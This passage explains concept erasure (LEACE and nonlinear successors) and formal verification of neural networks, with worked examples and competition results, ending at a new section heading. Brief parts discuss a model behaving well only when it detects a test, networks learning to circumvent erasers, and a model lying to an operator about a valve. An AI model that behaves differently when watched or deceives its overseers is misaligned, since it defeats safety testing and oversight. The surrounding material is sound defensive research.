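Correcting activations moves one probe's reading into a target range, but another direction may still carry the same concept. Concept erasure tries to edit the activations so that no later part of the network can extract the concept from them. The idea is that a system cannot act on information it does not have. A clerk who isn't told an applicant's religion cannot discriminate by it unless the applicant's surname or address reveals it.

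In information theory, a concept z, such as the gender of a text's author, is fully erased from the edited activations r if r and z are independent, meaning that knowing r never changes the odds of any value of z. Anything a program computes from r alone is then also independent of z. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a theorem that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. The theorem applies to any program, whether a linear probe or a superintelligence. However, independence is hard to achieve, and the best-known method with a proof achieves something weaker.

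### The theorem behind LEACE

That method is least-squares concept erasure, or LEACE, which Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) introduced in *LEACE*. It protects a concept against linear readers. Activations x linearly guard z if no linear predictor of z from x beats a constant predictor, which ignores x and always gives the same answer. The comparison uses average loss, and it must hold for every convex loss, a family that includes the squared error and the logistic loss used to fit most probes. By the theorem, x linearly guards z exactly when

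Cov(x, z) = 0

The covariance of an activation xᵢ with z is the average of (xᵢ − mean of xᵢ) × (z − mean of z), and the condition requires this covariance to be zero for every activation. For a yes-or-no concept, this happens exactly when each activation has the same average over examples with the concept as over examples without it.

To prove this, suppose some activation xᵢ has a non-zero covariance c with z, and variance v. Predicting z as its mean plus (c/v)(xᵢ − the mean of xᵢ) lowers the average squared error by c²/v compared with the best constant. Now suppose all the covariances are zero. Any linear score then has the same average in both groups. Because a convex loss curves upwards, replacing the score with that average, which is a constant, never increases the average loss.

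If the covariance is not zero, LEACE applies the map

r(x) = x − Σ^(1/2) Q Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

Here μ is the average of x, and Σ is the covariance matrix of x, which lists the covariance of every pair of activations. Σ^(1/2) is the symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues whose square is Σ, and Σ^(−1/2) is its inverse, or its pseudoinverse if it has no inverse. Q is the projection onto the direction Σ^(−1/2)Σ_xz, where Σ_xz lists the covariance of each activation with z. Read from right to left, the formula centres the activations, rescales them so that every direction has the same variance, picks out the part that varies with z, returns it to the original scale and subtracts it.

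For a yes-or-no concept, the same map has a simpler form. Let ẑ be the best least-squares prediction of z from the activations, measured from its mean. Then

r(x) = x − Σ_xz ẑ / Var(ẑ)

so each activation loses the part of it that ẑ predicts.

This form also explains why LEACE makes the smallest average squared change to the activations of any linear edit that removes the covariance. Such an edit must subtract from xᵢ a linear function g of the activations that has the same covariance with z as xᵢ does. The error z − ẑ is uncorrelated with every activation, so g's covariance with z equals its covariance with ẑ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the variance of g is at least Cov(g, ẑ)²/Var(ẑ), with equality only if g is a multiple of ẑ. LEACE subtracts a multiple of ẑ, so it achieves this minimum.

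For example, let z and e be independent coin flips with values −1 and 1, and let the activations be x₁ = z + e and x₂ = e. Only x₁ covaries with z. Setting x₁ to zero would remove the covariance with an average squared change of 2. The best prediction of z is x₁ − x₂, which here equals z. LEACE subtracts this prediction from x₁ and leaves (e, e), so both activations still contain the information about e, and the average squared change is 1. Once engineers have fitted the map, they can apply it to new inputs without knowing z.

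The averages and covariances come from a sample, and the proof covers only that sample. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that some difference between the group averages can remain on new data. If the original signal is strong, the squared size of the remaining difference grows in proportion to the number of activations divided by the number of examples.

### Two coordinates and their product

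Let x be uniform on {−1, 1}², so that the four points (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) are equally likely, and let z = x₁x₂. Since x₁² is always 1,

Cov(x₁, z) = E[x₁²x₂] = E[x₂] = 0

and the covariance of x₂ with z is zero for the same reason. Σ_xz is therefore zero, Q is zero, and r(x) = x. LEACE changes nothing. The theorem is correct that x linearly guards z, yet anyone who multiplies the coordinates recovers z every time.

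A neural network can do the equivalent in its next layer. Many networks use a unit called ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Consider

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) − 1

If the coordinates are equal, one of the units outputs 2 and the result is 1. If they differ, both units output 0 and the result is −1. Two units are enough to turn a concept that no linear reader could use into one that every later layer can read directly. LEACE's guarantee covers only linear readers, which excludes deep networks because they alternate weighted sums with nonlinear steps like this one.

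Even for linear predictors, the theorem's guarantee covers convex losses but not accuracy. A convex loss depends on how far a score misses, while accuracy depends only on whether it misses. The rule "predict 1 if x₁ + x₂ is above 1, and −1 otherwise" is therefore able to get three of the four points right, although a constant prediction gets only two.

One response is concept scrubbing, developed by Belrose and colleagues, which applies LEACE at every layer. If one layer makes the concept linearly readable, the next eraser removes it. Scrubbing part-of-speech information from language models made them much worse at predicting text, which suggests that they rely on it. But the nonlinear steps within each layer can use a product of activations before the next eraser runs. Belrose and colleagues also suggest that a network trained with the erasers in place might learn to circumvent them by encoding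 the concept nonlinearly.

A variant of linear erasure called Oracle LEACE uses each example's true label, which allows a smaller edit. EleutherAI's *Oracle LEACE* warns that this can increase the information available to nonlinear readers. Suppose an activation is always 0 or 1, and is 1 for 70% of one group and 30% of an equally large second group. A reader could guess the group with 70% accuracy. Oracle LEACE shifts each group's average to 0.5, so the first group's values become −0.2 and 0.8 and the second group's become 0.2 and 1.2. The averages now match, but each value occurs in only one group, so a nonlinear reader could identify the group with certainty.

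### Classifiers that read erased activations

Some uses of erasure involve no later layers. For example, a company might erase gender from a network's final activations and train a single linear classifier on the result. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022), Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell studied whether such a classifier's predictions could still reveal the erased concept.

They proved that a classifier with two possible answers cannot leak a yes-or-no concept if the activations are guarded against predictors that output only two levels of confidence. LEACE's condition does not ensure that the activations are guarded in this way. In the product example, the rule that is right three times out of four is such a predictor, and its answers leak some information about z.

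The proof fails when there are more than two answers. In the product example, suppose a classifier has four answers, one for each corner of the square. It computes the linear scores x₁ + x₂, −x₁ + x₂, −x₁ − x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and picks the highest. For the point (1, −1) the scores are 0, −2, 0 and 2, so it picks the fourth. Its answer identifies the corner, which determines z. Each score is linear, but picking the highest is not. The data-processing inequality doesn't rule this out, because it concerns readers with unlimited abilities, who could have recovered z from x anyway, while a limited reader can gain from computation done by the classifier.

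Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on short biographies, using activations from BERT, an early language model. After they removed gender with another linear method, linear classifiers could guess it at most 2% more accurately than by always choosing the more common gender. They then trained classifiers to reveal gender through their answers, and those with four to eight possible answers did so perfectly. Classifiers trained to distinguish two professions revealed far less. An adversary can therefore recover gender even though ordinary training may not expose it. A language model's readout function is linear but chooses among many thousands of tokens, and Ravfogel and colleagues reject the earlier argument that its linearity would prevent it from recovering an erased concept.

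### Perfect erasure and its price

To stop every reader, r has to be independent of z. In terms of mutual information, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another, this means I(r; z) = 0. It is easy to achieve by replacing every activation with zero, so the useful question is how much else can survive. Researchers at UNC Chapel Hill and Google derived a bound in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025):

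I(r; x) ≤ H(x | z)

The right-hand side is the uncertainty about x that remains once z is known. The derivation splits the information r carries about x into its information about z, which is zero, and its information about x given z, which cannot exceed H(x | z). In the product example, x contains two bits and z accounts for one of them, so a perfect eraser can keep at most one bit. Keeping x₁ and discarding x₂ reaches this limit, since x₁ alone carries no information about z. An eraser that keeps 1.5 bits must leak at least half a bit about z.

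The analysis assumes finitely many possible activation lists, each occurring in only one concept group. For some distributions, no eraser reaches the bound. The bound also weights all bits equally, although users care mainly about the ones needed for their task.

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, measured how much useful task performance is lost in practice when a concept is hidden from nonlinear probes. Their method, Obliviator, relies on the fact that two variables are independent exactly when no function of one covaries with any function of the other. It trains a network to reduce the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which adds up squared covariances over a broad family of smooth functions. In the product example, that family contains a function that equals x₁x₂ on all four points, so HSIC detects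 the dependence that ordinary covariance misses. After each small training step, the researchers recorded how well nonlinear probes could still find the unwanted concept and how well a classifier could still do a useful task.

On biographies and tweets, Obliviator brought the probes' accuracy close to chance, whereas the best rival methods stopped 8 to 14 percentage points short. Erasure also made the representations less useful, but the loss was smaller when the eraser had labels for the useful task and could protect it explicitly. With labels, erasing gender from the activations of DeepSeek-LLM-7B only slightly reduced accuracy in identifying professions, while the trade-off for BERT was clearly worse. Akbari and colleagues conclude that the trade-off partly reflects how a model mixes concepts, and that more capable models separate them better. The trade-off was also worse when the sample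 was skewed so that one group wrote most of the happy tweets and the other most of the sad ones.

HSIC proves independence only if it is zero for the whole distribution. Obliviator reduces a sample estimate of HSIC, so the evidence that it works is that the probes failed, and a stronger probe might succeed. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) describe a method that keeps only directions along which the groups have matching distributions, but they write that the problem remains largely open. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that it is intractable in general, and mention that a representation could hold a concept in encrypted form. Such activations would look like noise to any practical probe.

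### Independence with exact reconstruction

In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (October 2026) train an encoder that turns a representation x into a new representation r, and a decoder that rebuilds x from r and the erased concept z. They prove that if r is independent of z, so that even a nonlinear reader can learn nothing about z from r, and the decoder rebuilds x exactly, then r keeps H(x | z) bits of information about x, the most that any perfect eraser can keep.

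In the product example, the encoder could output r = x₁. The decoder receives x₁ and z and computes x₂ = x₁z, which is correct because x₁² = 1. Both conditions hold, and r keeps one bit, the maximum under the bound.

The theorem assumes that x is a one-to-one function of z and some other content u, that u is independent of z, and, for this result, that the variables are discrete. The second assumption is often false. In real biographies, for example, profession and gender are related. The protection against nonlinear readers merely restates the assumption that r and z are independent. Exact reconstruction adds the guarantee that nothing besides z is lost. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that their training, which penalises reconstruction error and an estimate of HSIC, may not achieve exact reconstruction or independence.

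But their measured results are better than Obliviator's. The table gives the accuracy of classifiers that try to recover gender and profession from the biographies after erasure. For BERT, 56% accuracy on gender is about chance.

| Model | Gender | Profession, Simai and colleagues | Profession, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
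| LLaMA | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

Obliviator's higher figure for BERT comes from the version that uses profession labels. The lower figure comes from the version without them, and Simai and colleagues also used none. Separating concepts before erasing one of them may further reduce the loss of accuracy. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, report that this step raised accuracy on the worst-served group by about 22 points on average, with similar leakage.

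### When the concept and the task go together

Better optimisation cannot remove every conflict between hiding one piece of information and preserving another. He et al. consider a hospital that shares a network's activations for chest X-rays so that others can detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. The hospital wants to hide whether the patient had a chest tube, because that reveals past treatment. But tubes are a common treatment for pneumothorax, and in their data from a New Zealand hospital, 88% of images with a tube showed the condition, compared with 11% of images without one.

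If a linear score computed from the erased activations contains no information about the tube beyond what the diagnosis provides, its average is a for patients with pneumothorax and b for patients without, whether or not they have a tube. The average is 0.88a + 0.12b across all patients with a tube and 0.11a + 0.89b across all patients without one, a difference of 0.77(a − b). Linear guardedness requires this difference to be zero, so a = b, and the average score no longer differs between patients with and without pneumothorax.

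An eraser that hides the tube from linear readers across the whole population must therefore either destroy the linear signal for the disease or leave information about the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. He and colleagues prove a matching result for full independence, so the same trade-off applies to nonlinear erasers. After LEACE, an attacker who had both the activations and the diagnosis could still detect tubes among patients who shared that diagnosis. An auditor could have missed this leak and concluded that the erasure was safe, because an attacker who had only the activations did worse at detecting tubes than someone who knew only the diagnosis. The same kind of leak appeared in four vision models across 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces.

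Their alternative, TC-LEACE, removes the difference in averages separately within each diagnosis and leaves in whatever information the diagnosis itself reveals. Linear classifiers regained most of the accuracy they had lost under LEACE, and leakage within each diagnosis was about the same. The guarantee still covers only linear classifiers and only the data used to fit the method.

### What a safety case would need to erase

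Developers might want to erase a model's knowledge that it is being tested. If the model's activations were independent of whether it faced a test or a real task, it could not behave well only when tested. But safety tests contain far more dangerous requests than ordinary use does, so erasing every sign of a test would also erase much of the difference between dangerous and harmless requests, which the model needs in order to refuse dangerous requests. Following TC-LEACE, developers could instead erase only the signs of a test that the content of the request does not explain, and design tests whose content resembles real use.

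Erasure is less suited to removing dangerous knowledge. All these erasers remove a label that varies from one input to the next, such as "this text is about pathogens". A model's knowledge of how to make a pathogen is in its weights, and erasing the label does not remove it. Erasing the label may even make things worse, because the model can no longer recognise the topic and refuse to discuss it, and a monitor that reads the erased activations can no longer flag it.

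Perfectly erasing a concept from a representation hides it only from a system that has no other relevant information. He and colleagues illustrate this with two independent random bits, w and z. A representation that holds only their exclusive or, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match, is independent of z, but anyone who also knows w can work out z. The product example has the same structure. Keeping x₁ and discarding x₂ erases z perfectly, but a system can recover z if x₂ is available elsewhere, for instance in the activations of an earlier word.

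If s stands for everything else the system can obtain, the guarantee therefore holds only if r and s together are independent of z. Designers can aim for this in a closed system, such as a classifier that receives only the erased activations and returns one answer. For an agent that can search the web, s includes the web. A capable agent may also infer an erased fact from others that nobody thought to erase, as a chemist can often reconstruct a missing step in a synthesis from the steps before and after it.

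## Proving a property of a trained network for every input

Steering and erasure change a network's activations. Formal verification leaves the trained network as it is and asks whether its outputs can ever break a rule. People choose a set X of inputs and a set U of unsafe outputs, and a verifier tries to show that

f(x) is not in U, for every x in X

where f is the function that the network computes. In practice, the verifier searches for a counterexample, which is an input in X whose output lies in U. If it finds one, the property is false. If it rules out every input in X, the property is a theorem about f, and people have a worst-case guarantee.

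Researchers study local robustness more than any other property, according to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026). Suppose a classifier labels a photograph x₀ as a dog. X contains every image that differs from x₀ by at most ε in each pixel value, and U contains every output in which some other class scores at least as high as "dog". A proof shows that no such change to the photograph, accidental or malicious, alters the label.

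### Bounding the output

Consider a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and two ReLUs, which replace negative numbers with 0:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

This is the absolute value of x, so y never exceeds 1. A verifier is not given this fact and has to prove the bound from the weights.

The method that needs the least computation is interval arithmetic, which calculates a lower and an upper bound for each neuron in turn. Since x and −x both lie in [−1, 1], ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) both lie in [0, 1]. Adding the two upper bounds gives y ≤ 2, which is true but too weak, because the method ignores the fact that both ReLUs depend on the same x. For y to reach 2, x would have to be 1 and −1 at once.

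The looseness of interval bounds compounds in deep networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced a tighter method with intervals in parts of networks with 256 neurons per layer. This moved the output bounds by about 4 to 6 in a four-layer network and by more than 700 in a six-layer one.

The tighter method is linear relaxation. If a ReLU's input x lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

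λx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l)

for any slope λ from 0 to 1. The upper bound is the straight line that joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. With l = −1 and u = 1, it gives ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds these, x cancels and leaves y ≤ 1. A method called CROWN does this for whole networks, working back from the output until it has a bound written in terms of the original inputs.

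Relaxation can also be too loose. Take

h = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.5)

on the same range. It is 0 for negative x, rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. To bound h from above, the verifier needs an upper line for the first ReLU and a lower line for the second, which gives

h ≤ (x + 1)/2 − 2λ(x − 0.5)

The right-hand side is a straight line in x, so it is largest at one end of the range. It equals 3λ at x = −1 and 1 − λ at x = 1. With λ = 0 the bound is 1. The best choice, λ = 1/4, lowers the bound to 0.75. An extension called α-CROWN searches for the best slopes automatically, but here even the best slope cannot prove that h stays at or below its true maximum of 0.5.

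Interval arithmetic and relaxation are sound (they never confirm a false property) but incomplete (they may fail to confirm a true one). The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) warns that such methods "can make stupid mistakes due to severe overapproximations", but adds that they work well in practice.

### Splitting into cases

When the bounds are too loose, a verifier can divide the problem into cases. For y, it splits the range at x = 0. If x is in [0, 1], then ReLU(−x) is 0 and ReLU(x) is at most 1, so even intervals give y ≤ 1. If x is in [−1, 0], then ReLU(x) is 0 and ReLU(−x) is at most 1, which gives the same bound. The two cases cover every input, which proves y ≤ 1.

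The same split lets the verifier prove that h ≤ 0.5. On [−1, 0] both ReLUs are 0, so h = 0. On [0, 1] the first ReLU equals x, and the relaxation becomes h ≤ x − 2λ(x − 0.5), which is λ at x = 0 and 1 − λ at x = 1. Setting λ = 1/2 gives the bound of 0.5. The verifier did not have to split on the second ReLU, even though that ReLU's input can still be positive or negative on [0, 1].

This combination of splitting and bounding is called branch-and-bound. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a search tree. At each node, the verifier bounds the network's output. If the bounds exclude every unsafe output, it closes that branch. Otherwise it picks an undecided ReLU, one whose input could have either sign, and creates one branch where the ReLU is on and another where it is off. Once every ReLU on a branch is decided,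 the network is linear there, and the verifier can check it exactly. Given enough time, the search therefore ends in a proof or a counterexample.

The difficulty is time, because each undecided ReLU can double the number of branches. With n undecided ReLUs, there can be up to 2ⁿ cases, which is about a million for n = 20 and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for n = 300. Real searches are usually far smaller because some combinations never occur, such as both ReLUs in y being on, and closing a branch near the top of the tree removes everything below it. Many ReLUs also need no split. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, call a ReLU stable if the bounds on its input do not cross zero, which means it is either always on or always off within the region.

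Researchers also save work by reusing results across related questions about the same network. Elsaleh and colleagues record combinations of ReLU states that cannot occur and skip them in later searches, which made verification up to 1.9 times as fast. Das and colleagues reuse bounds from the middle layers, but found that the benefit varies widely between networks. Their improved version was on average 1.13 times as fast as the previous one. In the worst case, doubling the speed lets a verifier handle only one more undecided ReLU in the same time.

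### Why no method is fast on every network

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues introduced a verifier called Reluplex and proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. They proved this by translating 3-SAT, a well-known hard problem, into questions about networks. A 3-SAT formula consists of true-or-false variables and clauses such as "a or not b or c", and the problem is to find values that make every clause true.

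The translation is short enough to give here. Let each variable be a network input between 0 and 1, where 1 means true. For the clause above, use the unit

ReLU(1 − a − (1 − b) − c)

If the inputs are all 0 or 1, this is 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is true. Let the first output be 1 minus the sum of these units over all clauses, so that it reaches 1 only if every clause is true. The network must also reject inputs between 0 and 1, such as 0.5. The expression x − ReLU(2x − 1) is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive between them, so let the second output be the sum of this expression over all variables. An input that makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0 is a solution of the formula. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether such an input exists would solve 3-SAT quickly.

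Because verification is NP-complete, a method that solved every verification problem in polynomial time would make it possible to solve thousands of other problems in scheduling, logistics and logic in polynomial time too. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists, but nobody has proved that it doesn't. A stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, asserts that the worst case takes exponential time, but NP-completeness alone does not show this.

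The result concerns the hardest networks in an infinite family, and a particular network may be much easier to verify. The annual competition for verifiers includes 100 networks built from random 3-SAT formulas with 2 to 100 variables, and four tools solved all of them in 2026. Developers can also train networks so that their bounds stay tight, which makes proofs easier to find.

### From ACAS Xu to the 2026 competition

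The first well-known test of these methods was ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft on turns to avoid collisions. It uses 45 networks, each with five inputs that describe the aircraft's situation, 300 ReLUs in six layers, and five outputs that score possible pieces of advice. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. One requires that if the other aircraft is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit.

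Such properties cover a whole region of flight situations, and a person can judge whether each one makes sense. But according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the original runs to prove them took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

The competition still uses ACAS Xu, with four properties checked on all 45 networks and six others checked on one network each, for a total of 186 problems. In 2026, each tool had 116 seconds per problem. Three tools, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT, solved all 186, proving the property in 139 cases and finding a counterexample in the other 47. PyRAT needed less than three seconds for each of the first 45 problems. Part of the speedup comes from better relaxations, and part comes from graphics processors, which can bound thousands of branches at once.

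The field has also grown. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, counted 8 participating teams and 16 sets of problems in the main track. A year later, the competition had 13 tools and 24 sets, with 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164. A deliberately simple tool without branch-and-bound solved 1,551, so many of the problems were easy.

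### What makes a network hard to verify

The largest network in the competition is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (weights and similar adjustable numbers). But these results for α,β-CROWN show that parameter counts are a poor guide to difficulty. The last column shows how many properties it proved, refuted and left undecided.

| Networks | Parameters | Property | Time limit per problem | Proved / refuted / undecided |
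|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | Flight stays stable | About 30 s | 68 / 12 / 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Collision-avoidance rules | 116 s | 139 / 47 / 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Label survives small changes to all pixels | 100 s | 123 / 0 / 77 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Label survives small changes to all pixels | 100 s | 127 / 33 / 40 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | Label survives small changes to all pixels | 100 s | 139 / 38 / 23 |
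| Networks with two inputs | 17,000–67 million | Output stays on one side of a number | 10 min on average | 20 / 12 / 0 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | Label survives changes to between one pixel and all of them | 20 min on average | 18 / 0 / 0 |

A proof's difficulty depends on how many ReLUs remain undecided, and that number varies with the property as well as the network. In VGG-16's first layer, each neuron takes input from a three-by-three patch of pixels. A change to one pixel can therefore affect at most 576 of that layer's 3.2 million neurons, and the rest stay fixed. The networks with up to 67 million parameters have only two inputs, and most of their weights are zero. The drone controller is tiny, yet only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of its 68 true properties.

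Properties that sound alike can differ greatly in how hard they are to prove. Showing that an image's classification stays the same however three particular pixels change takes one proof. If an attacker may choose any three pixels of a 28-by-28 image, the verification must cover about 80 million choices.

The problem sets for the vision transformers and the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet classifiers exclude images that a quick relaxation could handle, so the undecided share would be lower on unfiltered images. For the TinyImageNet classifier, α,β-CROWN typically found a counterexample in one or two seconds, while proofs often took 20 to 40 seconds.

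Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers trained for robustness, using all 10,000 test images for each classifier and allowing 1,000 seconds per image. When every colour value could change by up to 2/255 of its range, one network labelled 83.5% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly. The verifier proved that for 66.0% of the images the label was correct and no allowed change would alter it, and it ran out of time on 6.6%. A wider network was slightly more accurate, at 85.4%, but the proven share fell to 60.3% and the share of timeouts rose to 14.3%. When changes of up to 8/255 were allowed, the first type of network labelled only 57.2% of the images correctly, and the proven share was 35.5%.

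Even when the verifier succeeds on an image, the proof covers only pictures that are almost identical to it. A new photograph needs a new proof, so a self-driving car would have to run the verifier on each camera frame before it could rely on the label.

### Trusting the verifier

Anyone who relies on a verifier's proof assumes that the verifier has no bugs. In the 2026 competition, the organisers scored 94 of NeuralSAT's results and 58 of nnenum's as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. They scored one of α,β-CROWN's results this way and none of Vibecheck's or PyRAT's.

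Nobody knows the right answer to many of these problems, so an error can go unnoticed. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. But the people who set those problems had removed nearly all images with counterexamples, and they warn that the set may fail to expose false proofs. ACT also gave ten incorrect results on other problems. For both reasons, its 200 proofs are weak evidence of what verifiers can do with transformers.

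Rounding can also violate a proof's assumptions. Many verifiers model a network as computing with exact real numbers, but a computer rounds at every step. If a score is extremely close to the limit, the theorem may hold for the exact network but not for the one in use.

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created the verifier Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It came second in the competition, with 3,108 problems solved. AI is already helping to write verifiers, but Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme requires that AI never write the checker. One remedy is for the verifier to write out its proof, so that a small program written by people can recheck it. Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal for the competition.

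### Spreading the work over several processors

Verification takes much more memory than running a network, because the verifier stores bounds and slopes as well as weights. Vorobyov and Ilyushin used two techniques from large-model training to split the memory use between two graphics processors.

In the first method, called tensor parallelism, each processor stores half the weights and does half the calculation. For a network with one very wide layer, this reduced peak memory per processor from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. But to avoid constant communication between them, the processors had to use intervals for some inner layers, which caused the loose bounds described earlier.

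In the second method, fully sharded data parallelism, each processor also stores half the weights but fetches the rest of a layer just before using it. The bounds were identical to those computed on one processor, and peak memory fell by 34–39% on wide networks.

Neither technique removes the main use of memory in branch-and-bound, which is storing slopes for all the open branches. For a digit classifier with 1.5 megabytes of weights, these slopes took up about 1.5 gigabytes, so dividing the weights between processors saved no memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin suggest dividing the slopes next, but they have not yet tested more than two processors.

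More processors can also search different branches at the same time. This helps when a problem is slightly too large, but not when the number of branches grows exponentially. If each undecided ReLU doubles the work, a million times as many processors can handle only about 20 more ReLUs in the same time.

### Transformers and language models

Verifiers have made less progress with transformers, the architecture used for language models, than with ReLU networks. A verifier can split a ReLU at zero into two straight pieces and treat each exactly. A transformer's attention layers multiply activations by one another and pass them through smooth, curved functions. Splitting one of these functions leaves pieces that are still curved, so each split tightens the verifier's bounds without making them exact.

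The vision transformers in the competition have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. Their designers made them smaller than usual and replaced a standard component with one that is easier to bound. The models label only about 60% of test images correctly. No problem in the competition involves a model that generates text, and even Llama-3.1-8B has about 100,000 times as many parameters as the largest of these transformers. Hai Duong and colleagues, who develop NeuralSAT, have begun work on bounds for large GPT models, the family behind ChatGPT. Basing proofs on an explanation of how the network works might also shorten them.

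Of the competition's problem sets, safeNLP comes closest to language. Its two networks have about 4,000 parameters each and sort sentences into two classes. One network recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, and the other recognises medical questions. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. For each test sentence, the researchers generate variants with the same meaning, draw the smallest box that contains all their lists, and ask whether the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. In 2026, the best tools settled all 1,080 cases, proving 418 and refuting 662.

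These proofs cover only the small classifier, not the language model that supplies its input. A new rephrasing may fall outside the box, where the guarantee does not apply. The box also contains points that no sentence produces, so some of the 662 counterexamples may not correspond to anything a user could type.

Generated text is harder to verify as it gets longer, because the number of possible replies grows rapidly. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible replies of 20 tokens, so exhaustive checking has to be limited to some of the possible continuations. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) applies such a limit and uses a logic for statements about probability, such as "the chance of reaching a bad state within ten steps is below 1%". The resulting guarantee covers only the continuations that were included.

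### Writing down what to prove

Even if computers became fast enough to verify the largest language models, people would still have to specify which outputs are unsafe. They do not know how to do this for many of the properties they care about.

Correct behaviour is hard to specify even for image classifiers. The lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) point out that a correct classifier should recognise a dog as a dog, but that it is extremely hard to write down which pictures show dogs. Anyone who could do so would probably not need a neural network. Local robustness avoids this problem by taking one labelled picture as given and requiring only that its near copies receive the same label. If the original label is wrong, a robust network will give the near copies the same wrong label.

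People might want to prove that a language model does not deceive them, but there is no fixed set of deceptive sentences to use as U. "The valve is closed" is honest if the valve is closed. When the valve is open, it is a mistake if the model misread a sensor, and a lie if the model read the sensor correctly and is trying to mislead an operator. In a play, it is a line of dialogue. A formula for deception would have to refer to the state of the valve, what the model represents about it, and what the operator will conclude. The first requires a world model, and there is no agreed formula for the other two.

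Text also has no obvious counterpart to ε, the limit on how much each pixel may change. A picture of a dog still looks like a dog after every pixel is altered slightly, but adding the word "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning, while rewording the whole sentence can preserve it.

Developers could train a second network to score texts for deception, then prove that the scores of the model's outputs stay below a limit. As with LiSeCo's probes, however, the proof would cover only the score, so the model could still produce deceptive text that the second network missed.

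### Why narrow properties are still worth proving

People who work on verification can reply that many dangerous systems have failures that are easy to describe. The competition's problems include a network that predicts when aircraft parts will wear out and networks that plan the output of power stations. In 68 of 69 cases involving the power stations, α,β-CROWN determined whether a plan would break physical limits by more than a set tolerance.

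In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) show how useful a narrow property can be. They trained a network to choose doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood becomes too high. They wanted to guarantee that the concentration never exceeds a safe limit, L, however many doses a patient receives. A verifier that checks a single network cannot prove this directly, because the guarantee also depends on the patient's body and has no time limit.

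They therefore looked for a property of a single decision that would be enough. In their model of the body, a dose D raises the concentration to a peak and then wears off. The peak is proportional to the dose, so it equals KD, where K depends on the patient. If the current concentration is c and the network chooses the dose f(c), it is sufficient that

c + K f(c) ≤ L

for every c up to L. If L is 20, c is 14 and K is 2, for example, the dose may be at most 3.

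The rest of the argument is by induction. Doses are far enough apart that all the earlier ones have peaked by the time a new one is given, so their combined contribution can only fall from c. The new dose adds at most K f(c), and the total stays within L. The same reasoning applies to every later dose. Sirman and colleagues used Marabou, a neural network verifier, for the inequality and Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, for the induction.

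The guarantee assumes that the body behaves like a single well-mixed container, which Sirman and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. It also assumes that K is right for the patient. If the kidneys deteriorate during treatment, they clear the drug more slowly and K rises, so a dose that satisfied the inequality at first may become too large. The inequality rules out only overdoses, so a network that never gave any antibiotic would satisfy it and leave the infection untreated.

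For a property this simple, engineers could instead leave the network unverified and cap each dose at (L − c)/K. Like the clipping step, the cap would still hold after retraining, while a proof about the network would have to be repeated. Verification shows in advance that the network itself respects the limit, so a cap would never need to override its choices. Verification is also useful where no simple cap exists. The aircraft network, for example, chooses between turns, and no single turn is always safe. A verified network can also be a small part of a larger system, such as a filter that screens a language model's inputs.

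## Proofs built on an explanation of how the network works

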